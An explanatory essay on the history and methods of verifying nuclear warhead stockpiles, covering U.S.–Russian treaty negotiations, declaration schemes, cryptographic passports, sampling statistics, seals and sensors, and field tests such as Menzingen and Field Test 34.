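The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, which introduced on-site inspections, abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987) sets out in detail how to destroy them. The owner took the missiles to an agreed site, where an inspector from the other country recorded their type and number. The inspector then watched the crew burn the rocket stages or blow them up, and crush what was left. For the Soviet SS-20, the crew also had to cut up the launch vehicle and remove at least 0.78 metres of its chassis behind the rear axle.

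The protocol has no such instructions for the warhead. Before a missile reached the site, its "nuclear warhead device and guidance elements may be removed". This wording makes removal optional, but the later steps are written for a missile without the device, since the crew had to crush the front section "minus nuclear warhead device". The treaty had no procedure for counting or dismantling the device, so its owner could store it, reuse its plutonium or fit it to another weapon.

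Safety was a good reason to remove a nuclear device before burning or blowing up its missile, but the two governments could have agreed to count the devices and dismantle them elsewhere. In *So Little Time, So Many Weapons, So Much to Do*, an early 1992 article, Paine and Cochran cite a senior Soviet arms expert who said that Moscow had tried to include the elimination of warheads in both the INF Treaty and START, and that the Reagan and Bush administrations had discouraged it. He was one unnamed official with a national interest in the story, but the American government's behaviour in the autumn of 1991 makes his account plausible.

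On 27 September 1991, with the Soviet Union falling apart, Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-based short-range nuclear weapons and some of its naval ones. He challenged the Soviet government to do the same, and Gorbachev soon made similar promises. Boris Yeltsin confirmed and somewhat expanded them for Russia in January 1992. The promises on both sides became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. Bush had proposed talks on how to store, transport and dismantle warheads safely, but he had not mentioned verification. On 28 September, the Pentagon said it did not "envision any formal verification regime" for the short-range and naval weapons.

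Defense Secretary Dick Cheney said the talks would be "more a sharing of information than it would be a treaty". Asked whether the administration had given up on verification, he pointed to the 12 kinds of on-site inspection in START. Paine and Cochran reply that none of them covered the dismantling of warheads. On 29 September the Pentagon said it would like the Soviet government to reveal how many warheads it had. Two days later the Pentagon's spokesman refused to say how many American naval weapons would remain, because they were "still going to be part of the arsenal".

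Soviet officials seemed more willing. That October a delegation came to Washington for an unofficial workshop. It included Victor Mikhailov, a deputy minister responsible for producing nuclear weapons, and the scientific director of one of the two Soviet design laboratories. The Soviet participants wanted inspections to start as soon as possible, even while the weapons were still with military units. Inspectors could put seals and tags on the warheads or their containers, then return periodically to check that nothing was missing. The US Energy Department forbade its laboratories' scientists to attend, and only one defied the ban.

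The workshop did not commit either government to anything, and Paine and Cochran were campaigning for such inspections. The Soviet officials also had a reason to be accommodating, because on the same visit they asked Congress for $200 million for warhead storage and $500 million for a plutonium store. But these officials ran the weapons complex, and they were discussing access to warheads that no treaty had covered. The American government did not pursue the idea.

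Officials in the Bush administration worried that verification would slow everything down, and the results partly support that concern. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, the initiatives took perhaps 17,000 short-range weapons out of service, the deepest nuclear reductions to date. But neither country could confirm what the other had done. According to the National Academies, some people later accused Russia of redeploying weapons that it had promised to withdraw. Russia denied it, and there were no agreed definitions, detailed data or inspections to settle the dispute.

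### From Biden's condition to the warhead freeze

When the Senate approved START I in 1992, then-Senator Joseph Biden added a condition to the resolution of ratification. In any further agreement to reduce strategic arms, the president had to "seek an appropriate arrangement," though not necessarily obtain one, for monitoring the number of stockpiled nuclear weapons in each country and the facilities that could produce material for them. The condition mentioned reciprocal inspections and exchanges of data. Its text refers to the danger of losing control of weapons in the former Soviet Union, and Fetter adds a concern that either country could quickly exceed START I's limits by loading warheads from storage. Negotiators had almost finished START II, so officials interpreted the condition as applying to a future START III.

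American policy then changed, though not consistently. In December 1993 Klaus Kinkel, the German foreign minister, proposed an international register of nuclear weapons. The United States rejected the proposal, but at about the same time it began to press Russia for more openness. In June 1994 the Energy Department published the size of the American stockpile for each year from 1945 to 1961 and the number of weapons retired or dismantled each year up to 1994, but not the current total.

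At a summit in September 1994, Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to exchange detailed information on their total stocks of warheads and nuclear material, and to keep doing so regularly. They repeated the commitment in May 1995. The following month the United States presented a draft agreement under which each government would confidentially give the other three sets of figures:

- its current totals of warheads and nuclear material
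- the number of weapons it had dismantled each year since 1980
- the type and amount of nuclear material it had produced each year since 1970

Russia declined to discuss the draft data exchange. James Goodby, who chaired the American side of the joint working group, recalled getting the impression from some Russian members that it "went well beyond what they were prepared to consider". The draft went further than the presidents' 1994 statement by asking for figures on decades of past production. Those figures would have helped to check the current total, but Russia may have found some of them hard to supply. Paine and Cochran had doubted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had one accurate inventory, since several competing military organisations held its warheads.

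The draft, however, only required the two governments to exchange numbers in confidence. No one would have had to enter a bunker or measure a warhead, so the risk of exposing warhead designs cannot explain why Russia refused even to discuss the draft.

Clinton and Yeltsin tried again in Helsinki in March 1997. They agreed that START III should make strategic warhead inventories more transparent and cover the destruction of warheads. They would explore short-range weapons and nuclear material separately. The START III talks were to begin only after both countries had ratified START II, which never took effect. In early 2000 the United States nevertheless presented a draft protocol on monitoring warheads, but the Russians were not interested. Fetter says disagreements over missile defence were the main obstacle to START III under Clinton, so the plan for warheads failed partly because of a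 dispute that was not about warheads.

The Bush administration that followed saw little need for such a plan. Secretary of State Colin Powell told senators in 2002 that Bush had said to Putin about Russia's forces, "you can do whatever you think you have to do for your security" (quoted in Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule*, 2010).

The last serious attempt to limit stored warheads came in 2020 and broke down over verification. In October the Trump administration offered to extend New START for one year if both countries also froze their total number of warheads, including those in storage. Russia agreed to a freeze on 20 October, but only without "any additional demands" from the United States. Reif and Bugos (2020), in *New START in Limbo Ahead of U.S. Election*, report that the Americans wanted each country to declare its total and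 eventually to accept monitors outside its warhead production plants. Marshall Billingslea, the American negotiator, told Schifrin of PBS that verification was "an intrinsic part" of any arms control deal. Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, complained of "verification for the verification's sake". Russia's terms excluded definitions, declarations and data exchanges as well as inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fate of New START Hinges on Biden*. The Congressional Research Service (2020) describes a narrower disagreement, over whether to settle verification before or after the extension. But under Russia's terms, neither country would have known the total the other had promised not to exceed. President Biden extended New START for five years in 2021 without a freeze.

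### The bunkers at the bomber bases

New START's treatment of bombers is a good test of why governments kept bunkers closed, because many of the usual difficulties were absent. The United States and Russia knew where each other's bomber bases were and had years of experience with inspections. According to Anderson and McDonald, inspectors could look into a bomber's weapons bay, but they would normally find it empty because crews kept the weapons in bunkers on the base. The treaty counted each nuclear bomber as one warhead and did not count the weapons in those bunkers.

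American and Russian bombers could carry between 6 and 20 weapons each, but the new rule would count each bomber as one warhead. Kristensen, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in March 2010, gave the example of Engels, a Russian base near Saratov. Its 36 bombers would count as 36 warheads, although there might be hundreds of weapons on the base. He then applied the rule to his estimates of both countries' forces at the time.

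| Strategic warheads, 2010 | Estimated as deployed | Counted under the new rule | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,100 | 1,650 | 450 |
| Russia | 2,600 | 1,740 | 860 |
| Both | 4,700 | 3,390 | 1,310 |

The rule left out 1,310 warheads, more than Britain, China, France, India, Israel and Pakistan had combined. It also freed room under the limit of 1,550 for either country to put more warheads on missiles, which reach their targets much faster.

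Kristensen writes that, according to American officials, the United States wanted to count the actual weapons, and Russia refused because it did not want inspectors in the storage bunkers at its bomber bases. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation agrees that Russia refused but is less sure why. It says Russia may have objected to inspections at the bases, and may also have wanted to keep not counting weapons stored there as deployed, as it had done under the 2002 Moscow treaty, while the United States did count them. Both accounts come from Americans, and neither includes a Russian explanation.

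The Center also defends the rule. Neither country routinely kept nuclear weapons on its bombers any more, so under a strict definition of "deployed", counting even one weapon per aircraft was too many. START had also counted bombers leniently, because they take hours to reach a target and commanders can call them back, so they are poorly suited to a surprise attack. The Center thought that if either country gained from the rule, it was the United States, which had more nuclear bombers. Kristensen answered that if negotiators had to choose an arbitrary number, 10 or 12 would have been closer to what the aircraft carried.

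He also thought the rule suited both governments. The lenient count helped Russia keep some parity with the larger American force, and it left the United States more room to put reserve warheads back on missiles. When a reporter asked Ellen Tauscher, the State Department's senior arms control official, to explain the rule, she talked about the treaty's importance instead. The American request to count bomber weapons covered only those near the aircraft, and would have left the large American reserve in central storage uncounted.

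Under the Moscow treaty, the United States counted weapons in the bunkers at bomber bases towards the limit of 2,200, but not weapons in central storage. Over the five years before 2010, it moved large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles from those bases to central storage sites. This was legal, and it put the weapons further from the aircraft, but it also lowered the treaty count without anyone having to dismantle a warhead.

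### Technology or political will

Governments needed no new technology to let inspectors into known bunkers at bomber bases and show them the containers, but they lacked the political will. Even a rough count would have been more accurate than counting each bomber as one warhead. Inspectors could not have ruled out a few hidden weapons, but START I's inspections had not given certainty about missiles either.

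Washington and Moscow switched positions on verification between 1991 and 1995, which is the clearest evidence that governments were making a choice and not simply waiting for better instruments. In October 1991 Soviet weapons officials wanted to start tagging warheads, but the American government did not want formal verification. By June 1995 the American government wanted warhead totals, and Russia would not discuss them. Political circumstances had changed, and no breakthrough in detectors explains the reversal. Later, Russia also had more reason to value its short-range weapons. Acton and colleagues say it keeps far more of them than the United States does to make up for what it sees as weaker conventional forces. Russia has also set a political condition that better detectors could not satisfy, insisting that the United States remove its nuclear weapons from Europe before any talks on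 limiting short-range weapons.

One explanation is that governments lacked the technology to verify warheads. The launcher treaties limited what satellites could count, and *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) argues that the verification tools of the time shaped many treaties as much as political will did. Acton and colleagues examined nine possible agreements, from launch notifications to a limit on all American and Russian warheads. They thought the technical barriers were manageable for all except the warhead limit, which would first require much more preparatory work by both governments. Billingslea, who was promoting such a limit in 2020, acknowledged that warheads were hard to find but believed that a mix of technology and procedures could solve the problem.

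An honest count at Engels would have covered only the weapons stored there. Russia could have moved others to a depot elsewhere, as the United States had done with its own bomber weapons. To limit the total, each government would need some assurance that the other had no undeclared bunkers, and neither had a tested way to get it. Weak technology can also reduce political will, because a government that opens its bunkers definitely gives up some secrecy but may learn little in return if the other country can hide warheads elsewhere.

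Politics stopped the 1995 exchange of totals and the counting of weapons at bomber bases, both of which were possible with the methods of the time. A verified limit on every warhead would also have run into technical problems, but the two governments never got far enough for those problems to stop them.

Experience suggests that political limits on inspections can change. The INF Treaty let Soviet inspectors into bases in five NATO countries. Anderson and McDonald argue that decades of inspections helped the United States and Russia accept checks under New START that they would probably have refused during the Cold War. Storage sites have been harder to open to inspectors, even when they no longer contain warheads. NATO once tried to list its former storage sites so that Russia could inspect them, but the effort stalled over legal and bureaucratic problems, partly because many of the sites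 now had private owners.

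## How declared warheads in storage could be counted

If the United States and Russia agreed to let each other's inspectors into their storage sites, each government would first make a declaration, a formal statement of what it holds and where. Without one, an inspector who found eleven containers in a bunker would not know how many should be there. Inspectors could check whether the entries in the declaration were correct, but not whether it was complete, because they would not see a warhead kept at an unlisted site.

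### From a national total to a list of serial numbers

In 2005 the National Academies described four levels of declaration, each more revealing than the last.

| Level | What the owner declares | What the other side can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Total number of weapons, with yearly figures since the first test and plans for the next five years | Compare the total with its own intelligence estimate |
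| 2 | The same figures for each type, and current numbers by status (deployed, reserve, retired) | See how many weapons could return to missiles and bombers |
| 3 | Name, location and map of every site, with the number of each type there | Choose a site and count |
| 4 | Serial number, type, status and location of each weapon | Match individual weapons to the list |

Even declaring a single total requires agreement on definitions, such as whether a half-assembled weapon counts. The Academies found no persuasive security reason for the United States, Russia, Britain, France or China to keep their totals secret. Inspections become possible only at the third level, because inspectors need a place to visit and a number to check. The Academies thought that very deep cuts would eventually require the fourth level, but did not expect governments to consider it seriously soon.

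Moving to more detailed declarations one level at a time delays the list that is hardest to fake. A government can easily invent a national total, but a false itemised list has to stay consistent across thousands of serial numbers, dates and places for years. If governments wait to exchange the itemised list until they trust each other enough, they lose the chance to check what each side assembles and dismantles in the meantime, and those checks would have helped build that trust.

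### A list the other side cannot read yet

The Academies' answer was to hand over the whole detailed list early, but sealed. One method is to encrypt each record with its own key and release keys only for the records an inspector picks. Another uses digests. A digest is a short string of characters that a public formula computes from a record. The slightest change to the record produces a completely different digest, and nobody can work backwards from the digest to the record. The procedure has four steps:

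1. The owner writes a record for each weapon, with its serial number, type, status and location, and adds a long string of random characters.
2. The owner computes a digest of each record and gives the other side only the digests.
3. Later, an inspector picks a digest, and the owner hands over the record behind it.
4. The inspector runs the formula on that record, confirms that the result matches the digest received earlier, and goes to see the weapon.

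The random characters prevent guessing. Without them, 5,000 known serial numbers and 500 bunkers would give only 2.5 million combinations, and an ordinary computer could calculate a digest for each in seconds and look for matches.

The Academies gave SHA-1, then a standard American formula, as an example. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 digest. An owner who could do that with two different warhead records could decide later which one to reveal, so a treaty would now need a newer formula.

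A digest proves that the owner has not changed a record since handing it over, but the record may have been false from the start. The deterrent is that the owner has to decide whether to lie before knowing which records the inspectors will open. If a fraction F of the records is false and inspectors open n at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

P = 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

Inspectors would need to open 22 records to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one false one if 10 per cent were false, 45 if 5 per cent were, and 230 if 1 per cent were.

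### A passport for each warhead

A list of warheads is out of date as soon as a crew moves one. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Neil Perry and Daniil Zhukov propose a running record for each warhead, which they call a passport. Whenever a crew moves, repairs or dismantles a warhead, the owner adds an entry with the time, place, status, operation and people responsible. Each entry also includes the digest of the previous one. This links the entries in a chain, so changing an old entry would break every later link.

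The owner sends the other side a digest of the new entry and a zero-knowledge proof, which is data that shows a statement about hidden information is true without revealing the information. Here, the proof shows that the change from the warhead's last entry to its new one obeys the treaty's rules. For example, each entry must be dated later than the one before, and dismantling may take place only at designated plants.

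Journeys must also take a plausible amount of time. Perry and Zhukov give the example of a Russian warhead travelling by train from Trekhgorny to Komsomolsk-na-Amure, which must take 72 to 80 hours under their imagined treaty. If a blizzard delays the train by a day, Russia cannot produce the usual proof. It must mark the entry as an exception and explain the delay, and the United States can accept the explanation or take the matter to a joint commission.

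At agreed intervals, each side picks some of the other's entries and asks to see particular fields. The owner can reveal the location and operation and keep the rest hidden, because the system seals each field separately before combining them into one digest. If the owner also reveals the link to the previous entry, the other side learns that the two entries belong to the same warhead. Until then, it cannot tell which entries go together or how many warheads the system tracks. Because neither government would trust a formula chosen by the other, the system computes every digest with both an American and a Russian formula and joins the results, so a cheat would have to break both formulas.

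Perry and Zhukov built a prototype and tested it on 92 Russian and 59 American updates, using a rented cloud server. Preparing a proof took about 37 minutes, and checking one took about 23 milliseconds. They calculate storage needs for a treaty with 10,000 updates a day. At the prototype's speed, preparing that many proofs a day would require about 260 such servers running continuously, a small expense for a nuclear-armed state.

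The proofs are useful only if the databases behind them are accurate. Perry and Zhukov would draw the entries from the inventory systems that each country already runs for its own use. They argue that governments have good reasons to keep these accurate, because someone could steal a warhead missing from the records, and foreign intelligence might expose false ones. This argument is convincing about mistakes but less so about deliberate cheating. A government could keep an accurate database for itself and feed the treaty system from a copy with 200 warheads removed. Every proof would still be valid, because the proofs test whether the entries follow the rules, not whether they match what is in the bunkers.

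Perry and Zhukov accept that the system would need on-site inspections and other monitoring alongside it. None of their sample rules compares the national total with a ceiling. To enforce a limit, the two governments would have to reveal the number of warheads at the start or work it out from opened entries.

In *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail*, Pomper, Moon and colleagues (2024) suggest supplementing the passports with physical measures. They would put sensors on the trucks, containers and handling equipment used to move warheads, then compare the sensor data with the passport entries. A truck movement with no matching entry would raise questions. Most of the sensors would monitor the equipment rather than the warhead, which makes them less intrusive. In the foreword, Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, points out that American bases would have to accept whatever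 the United States demanded of Russian ones. If the measures slowed military operations too much, the air force and navy would find them unacceptable.

### Inside a bunker

An owner with extra warheads would leave them off the list, so inspectors who checked the list would find every record accurate and every listed warhead in place. To find the extra warheads, they have to start from a bunker and check whether each warhead inside is on the list.

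In the National Academies' version, the inspectors name a declared site, and from that moment nobody there may move a weapon, drive a weapon transport vehicle in or out, or open a bunker door. The inspectors choose a bunker, and the owner gives them the records for it. Most weapons are probably in containers already, but the site's crew may cover anything sensitive before the inspectors go in. The inspectors then check each weapon's serial number against the records, much as the owner's staff do during a routine inventory.

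The owner can point out the warheads to inspectors because, as with missiles, it would gain little by presenting a fake unless it wanted credit for dismantling a warhead. If inspectors find a warhead with no valid serial number, that is strong evidence of a violation, even if they haven't counted the whole arsenal.

The inspectors must also confirm that the other objects in the bunker are not warheads. They can look inside an empty canister. To check a closed one, they put a neutron detector on one side and a weak neutron source on the other. The detector picks up neutrons from any unshielded plutonium, and the source shows whether something in the canister is absorbing neutrons. The detector alone might miss a uranium warhead, but adding the source would at least make the canister look suspicious. Some harmless objects, such as plutonium-powered generators, emit enough neutrons to look like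 a warhead.

The freeze on movement is easier to evade than it looks. Podvig (2023) explains in *Menzingen Verification Experiment* that inspectors announce they are coming hours before they name the site, and the host uses that time to prepare. Under New START, Russia sometimes moved mobile missiles out of a base after such a notice, which the treaty allowed. Podvig does not think the advance notice would ruin an inspection meant to show that a site is empty, because removing all its weapons would take several vehicles or aircraft, which satellites might see. To pass a count, however, the owner has to remove only the warheads above the declared number, and three of those might fit in one truck.

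### Ten bunkers out of 500

Inspectors can't visit every bunker, so they rely on sampling. The National Academies imagine a country that declares 500 bunkers with ten weapons in each, 5,000 in all. It has secretly put twenty in 100 of them, so its actual total is 6,000. The inspectors visit ten bunkers at random.

The chance that the first bunker is an honest one is 400 out of 500. If it is, 399 honest bunkers remain among 499, and so on. The chance that all ten are honest is:

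400/500 × 399/499 × … × 391/491 ≈ 0.105

The inspectors therefore have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one overfilled bunker. For N bunkers, of which M are overfilled and n inspected, the general formula is:

P = 1 − [(N − M)! × (N − n)!] / [(N − M − n)! × N!]

The exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers up to that number, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1.

If the ten visits find nothing wrong, it does not follow that the country is 90 per cent likely to be honest. That depends on what the inspectors believed beforehand. If C is the probability of honesty before the visits, the probability afterwards is:

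C′ = C / [1 − P × (1 − C)]

An inspector who was 90 per cent sure at first would now be about 99 per cent sure, and one who was 50 per cent sure would now be about 90 per cent sure.

The result also depends on how the owner cheats. With 100 extra weapons in ten bunkers, the chance of detection drops to 18 per cent. If the owner fitted the original 1,000 extra weapons into 72 bunkers by filling each to 24, the most that the Academies say a bunker typically holds, the chance would be 79 per cent. If the crew cleared the surplus from half of the overfilled bunkers before the inspectors reached them, the chance would fall from the original 90 per cent to about 65 per cent. If the owner put all the extra weapons in a 501st bunker that was not on the list, the chance would be zero, however many listed bunkers the inspectors visited.

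### Tags and seals

An owner could give two warheads the same serial number and store them in bunkers a thousand kilometres apart, where no inspector would see them together. A tag that is hard to counterfeit solves this problem. Under a limit of 5,000 stored warheads, inspectors could issue 5,000 tags and treat any untagged warhead as a violation.

A seal shows whether someone has opened a container or door. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that checks civilian nuclear material, uses seals and cameras so that its inspectors can visit less often. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that if the seals and cameras show that nobody has touched the material since the last count, that count is still correct.

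According to *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), many simple seals rely on a random physical pattern that an owner who breaks the seal cannot reproduce. For example, a seal might contain reflective flecks scattered through clear resin. The inspector photographs the pattern and compares the photograph with the seal on the next visit.

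Experts differ on how far to trust these devices. The National Academies wrote that some existing tags and seals would be extremely difficult to defeat without detection. But *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019), which discusses seals and cameras on spent reactor fuel, points out that people can open and reclose seals without detection, and can unplug or block cameras, deliberately or by accident. Even if the owner is honest and a forklift tears a seal by accident, inspectors cannot tell whether anyone has opened the container, so they have to check its contents again.

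### Watching gates and doors

Inspectors can also keep a count up to date by watching everything that enters and leaves a site. The INF Treaty allowed this at two missile plants, Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. For 13 years, inspectors from the other country could work there around the clock, measure every vehicle and look inside any large enough to hold a banned missile. At Votkinsk they also took X-ray-type images of canisters that held a permitted missile, because one of that missile's stages was similar in size to part of a banned missile.

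Inspectors would count the warheads in a depot once, surround the site with cameras and motion sensors, and check whatever passed through the gate. This is harder than monitoring a missile plant because warheads are smaller than missiles, and an owner could take one out in pieces. Guards would need radiation detectors at the gate, and a neutron or gamma-ray source to scan any container large enough to hold a shielded warhead. The system would work best at a depot with little vehicle traffic.

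Sensors can also monitor each bunker. The National Academies describe packages of cameras, motion sensors, radiation detectors and laser beams outside the door, in tamper-resistant boxes that send encrypted data abroad. Except in an emergency, the owner would give several days' notice before opening the door so that inspectors could attend. The exception is necessary for safety, but a cheating owner could use it as a pretext, so inspectors would have to count again after any opening that they did not attend.

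Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, built a prototype that works inside the bunker. Inspectors cover each container with a blanket that holds magnets and a radio tag. A camera watches for movement, another sensor detects changes in the magnetic field, and a computer sends either an alarm or an "all ok" message. Like the door sensors, this equipment would spend years on the owner's territory, so the inspectors would have to trust that nobody had altered it or replaced the live signal with a recording.

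### Radio waves in a steel container

*Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues, 2023) describes a method intended to avoid relying on trusted electronics. Radio waves in a closed metal room bounce off every surface many times, so the received signal depends on the position of everything inside and can serve as the room's fingerprint. An owner could defeat a single fingerprint by recording it, removing a warhead and playing the recording back. To prevent this, the method uses 20 small motorised aluminium mirrors, and each combination of mirror angles produces a different fingerprint.

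The inspector visits once to install the device. With the room closed, the inspector sets the mirrors to many random combinations, records the fingerprint for each and keeps the list secret. From then on, the inspector sends combinations from abroad, and the owner has to set the mirrors to match and return the fingerprint within a short time. Some of these combinations are not on the list, so the owner never knows which answers the inspector can check.

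The team tested this in a six-metre steel container holding empty oil drums. Over four weeks, the fingerprint for a given combination stayed stable enough to recognise. Moving one drum by about a millimetre changed the fingerprint by more than its normal variation, and moving the drum 7.5 millimetres changed the fingerprint as much as removing the drum.

Recording every possible answer would take about 15 billion years. Each of the 20 mirrors has at least eight positions that the receiver can distinguish, so there are at least 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, combinations, and each takes 0.4 seconds to record. Building an exact copy of the room would also be very difficult, especially if the inspector had added randomly shaped objects, such as balls of crumpled foil.

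The more serious threat is a neural network that learns to predict the fingerprints. The team trained one on about a million examples, and it could not fool the inspector when the device used 16 to 20 mirrors. But they estimate that 11 million examples would be enough to defeat 20 mirrors, and the owner could collect those in about eight weeks of continuous measurement. The prototype would therefore protect a room for about two months, while warheads can stay in storage for years. Adding mirrors would lengthen the protection. The estimate for 16 mirrors is two weeks, and if the same trend continued, 40 mirrors would protect a room for roughly eight or nine years, though this extrapolates far beyond the prototype's 20 mirrors.

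The fingerprint shows only that nothing has moved since the inspector's visit, so an inspector would still have to count the warheads first. An inspector would also have to return after any legitimate change, such as replacing a part or removing a warhead for repair. The team has not published a test with warheads or in a working bunker.

### Checking that a site is empty

*Evidence of absence* (Podvig, Snyder and Wan, 2018), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), argues that governments could verify the absence of warheads long before they agree on how to verify their presence, because an empty bunker contains no warhead secrets. Inspectors would need no serial numbers or unbroken record of each warhead's movements, and they could use radiation sources that would be unacceptable near a real warhead. Governments have removed nuclear weapons from many places,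 including former Soviet republics, South Korea and surface ships, but no one fully and directly verified any of these removals.

Podvig applies the idea to short-range weapons. Russia would move its warheads from about 35 storage sites near military bases to its 12 national depots. The United States would take home its roughly 100 bombs in Europe or put them in a central depot there. Inspectors would visit only the emptied sites, and neither country would have to declare how many warheads it owned.

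This would leave the stored warheads uncounted, as earlier treaties did, but farther from the aircraft and missiles that could use them. The depot that serves Russia's storage site in Kaliningrad is more than 1,000 kilometres away. Podvig acknowledges that either country could bring its warheads back in a crisis, but expects the other would notice the movement.

UNIDIR tested such an inspection on 8 March 2023 at a disused air defence site near Menzingen, Switzerland. The site measures about 600 by 400 metres and has 32 hardened bunkers. Six people played the inspectors, six played the hosts, who were led by Swiss army staff, and six observed. The inspectors gave two days' notice and formally named the site in Lucerne on the morning of the inspection, although everyone already knew where they were going. Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Partners with UNIDIR on Menzingen Verification Experiment*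 says that the organisers obtained satellite images to check that nobody removed anything while the inspectors were travelling.

The hosts had placed containers in some of the bunkers, a few with radioactive sources inside. The rules sorted objects into four categories, each with its own test:

- Inspectors could examine some objects by eye, or open them.
- For small closed containers, they measured neutrons, on the assumption that there was no room for much shielding.
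- Other containers required a measurement with an active radiation source.
- The last category was for vaults like those under the floors of NATO aircraft shelters, which the hosts would raise for the inspectors to see.

Before they entered any bunker, the inspectors checked the hosts' map, which marked the buildings that could hold nuclear weapons. In less than an hour and a half on foot, they found several structures that were not on it, including a guard station, a shelter for 12 people and a half-buried room labelled "Bierhalle" (beer hall). They also concluded that a row of garages marked as unsuitable could in principle hold warheads.

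The hosts refused to let the inspectors into one unmarked bunker, which they said was part of the launch control system. The inspectors measured its door, photographed it with an instant camera and found that it was identical to the bunkers marked as possible warhead stores. The hosts also refused access to a tall building at the end of a line of bunkers. Under the model treaty, the inspectors could only record their objections and send them to a joint commission. The commission might open a challenged building to a later inspection, but a cheating owner would have had time to empty it by then.

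The rules allowed the inspectors to enter two of the marked buildings, and the script specified in advance which two. In a real inspection, inspectors who picked two of 32 bunkers at random would have a 6 per cent chance of finding warheads hidden in one bunker, and a 44 per cent chance if the owner had hidden warheads in eight.

UNIDIR concluded from the experiment that the approach was viable. Podvig does not expect inspections to catch many violations directly. In past cases, he writes, the most reliable sign of cheating was a government's unwillingness to cooperate or explain itself. But a refusal does not prove cheating, since the Swiss hosts refused access to two buildings at a site with nothing to hide.

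## How to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning its design

A country has little reason to pass off dummies as warheads in a storage count, but it has a reason to do so during dismantlement. If it has promised to destroy 1,000 warheads and 200 of the objects it destroys are dummies, it keeps 200 real warheads that are recorded as destroyed. Dummies could also be useful in a storage count if the two governments planned to measure later cuts against that count, because a country could inflate its starting total with dummies and dismantle those first.

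*Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) calls these fakes "hoax objects". A hoax can have the wrong material or the wrong geometry. An owner might copy a warhead's shape but replace its weapon-grade plutonium with reactor-grade plutonium, which contains more plutonium-240 and is less useful to weapon designers. Or the owner might use weapon-grade plutonium but include too little of it, or arrange it in a shape that could never explode.

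An inspector could rule out both kinds by looking inside, but the owner would fear that a rival could use what the inspector learned to improve its own defences. According to the same paper, fear of leaks has kept governments from using warhead authentication in practice for more than fifty years. Several decades of research had not produced a technology that could both authenticate a warhead and protect its design, according to *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017).

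### Forty real weapons and 32 fakes

In 1967, the American government tested how far giving inspectors access to warheads conflicted with secrecy. It had offered to transfer 60,000 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union transferred 40,000, and each country would have got the material by destroying warheads in front of inspectors. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) describes a rehearsal called Field Test 34, in which American military officers played the foreign inspectors at four weapons plants. They examined 40 nuclear weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes, which the organisers had adapted from training weapons and conventional munitions.

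The inspectors worked at four levels of access, each including everything allowed at the level below. They had to call an object real unless they could give a reason to doubt it. The table combines the agency's results with counts of the secrets exposed during the weapon inspections. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010) reproduces those counts from the same test.

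| Access level | What it added | Real weapons identified | Fakes identified | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weighing and measuring the outside | 85% | 3% | 2 |
| 2 | Looking through open access doors, Geiger counter | 90% | 40% | 4 |
| 3 | Neutron counter, gamma-ray spectrometer, photographs | 92% | 53% | 6 |
| 4 | X-ray plates | 95% | 62% | 58 |

At the lowest level, where teams looked only at the outside of each object, they were right 48 per cent of the time on average, slightly worse than the 56 per cent they would have scored by calling every object real. Radiation detectors helped a good deal and exposed few extra secrets. X-rays exposed 52 more secrets but raised the share of fakes identified only from 53 to 62 per cent. The organisers had designed one of the four types of fake to pass even at that level.

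Some of the leaks were hard to foresee. Inspectors could measure an antenna on the outside of one weapon and work out the frequency of the radar that triggered the weapon. One team picked up a tiny radioactive sample in a work area that staff had cleaned in the normal way, and analysis of the sample revealed classified information. The agency concluded that inspectors would need access to the whole dismantling process to be reasonably certain that the weapons were real. In a paper exercise after the test, experts who received full details of the disassembly identified every object correctly, though some were only 99 per cent convinced that the weapons would have exploded at full power.

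The test also showed that a host can deceive inspectors when it supplies the instruments. Inspectors used the plants' own laboratories to analyse uranium and plutonium from the weapons, and the staff there tried to deceive them 187 times. In one method, the staff adjusted a mass spectrometer by remote control so that it showed 2 per cent more uranium-235 than the sample contained. The inspectors caught seven attempts, mostly because equipment malfunctioned or the staff made mistakes. A team of three professional scientists caught none of the 12 attempts to deceive them. The agency recommended that inspectors have complete control of the laboratory.

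### Testing declared properties

Later researchers had a machine make the intrusive measurement and show people only whether the object had passed. In the attribute method, the host declares properties of its warheads, and the machine tests for each one. In *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, Yan and Glaser list ten properties that laboratories have used or planned to use. Six concern plutonium's presence, isotopic ratio, mass, age, symmetry and freedom from oxide. The others concern uranium and high explosive.

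A gamma-ray detector can check the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes* (Göttsche and Kirchner, 2014) explains that both isotopes emit gamma rays with energies near 640 kiloelectronvolts (keV). Shielding absorbs gamma rays of nearly equal energy in nearly equal proportions, so a storage container barely changes the ratio between the two signals. Software separates the overlapping peaks and calculates the isotopic ratio. The usual requirement is a ratio below 0.1, and weapon-grade plutonium with 6 per cent plutonium-240 has a ratio of about 0.06.

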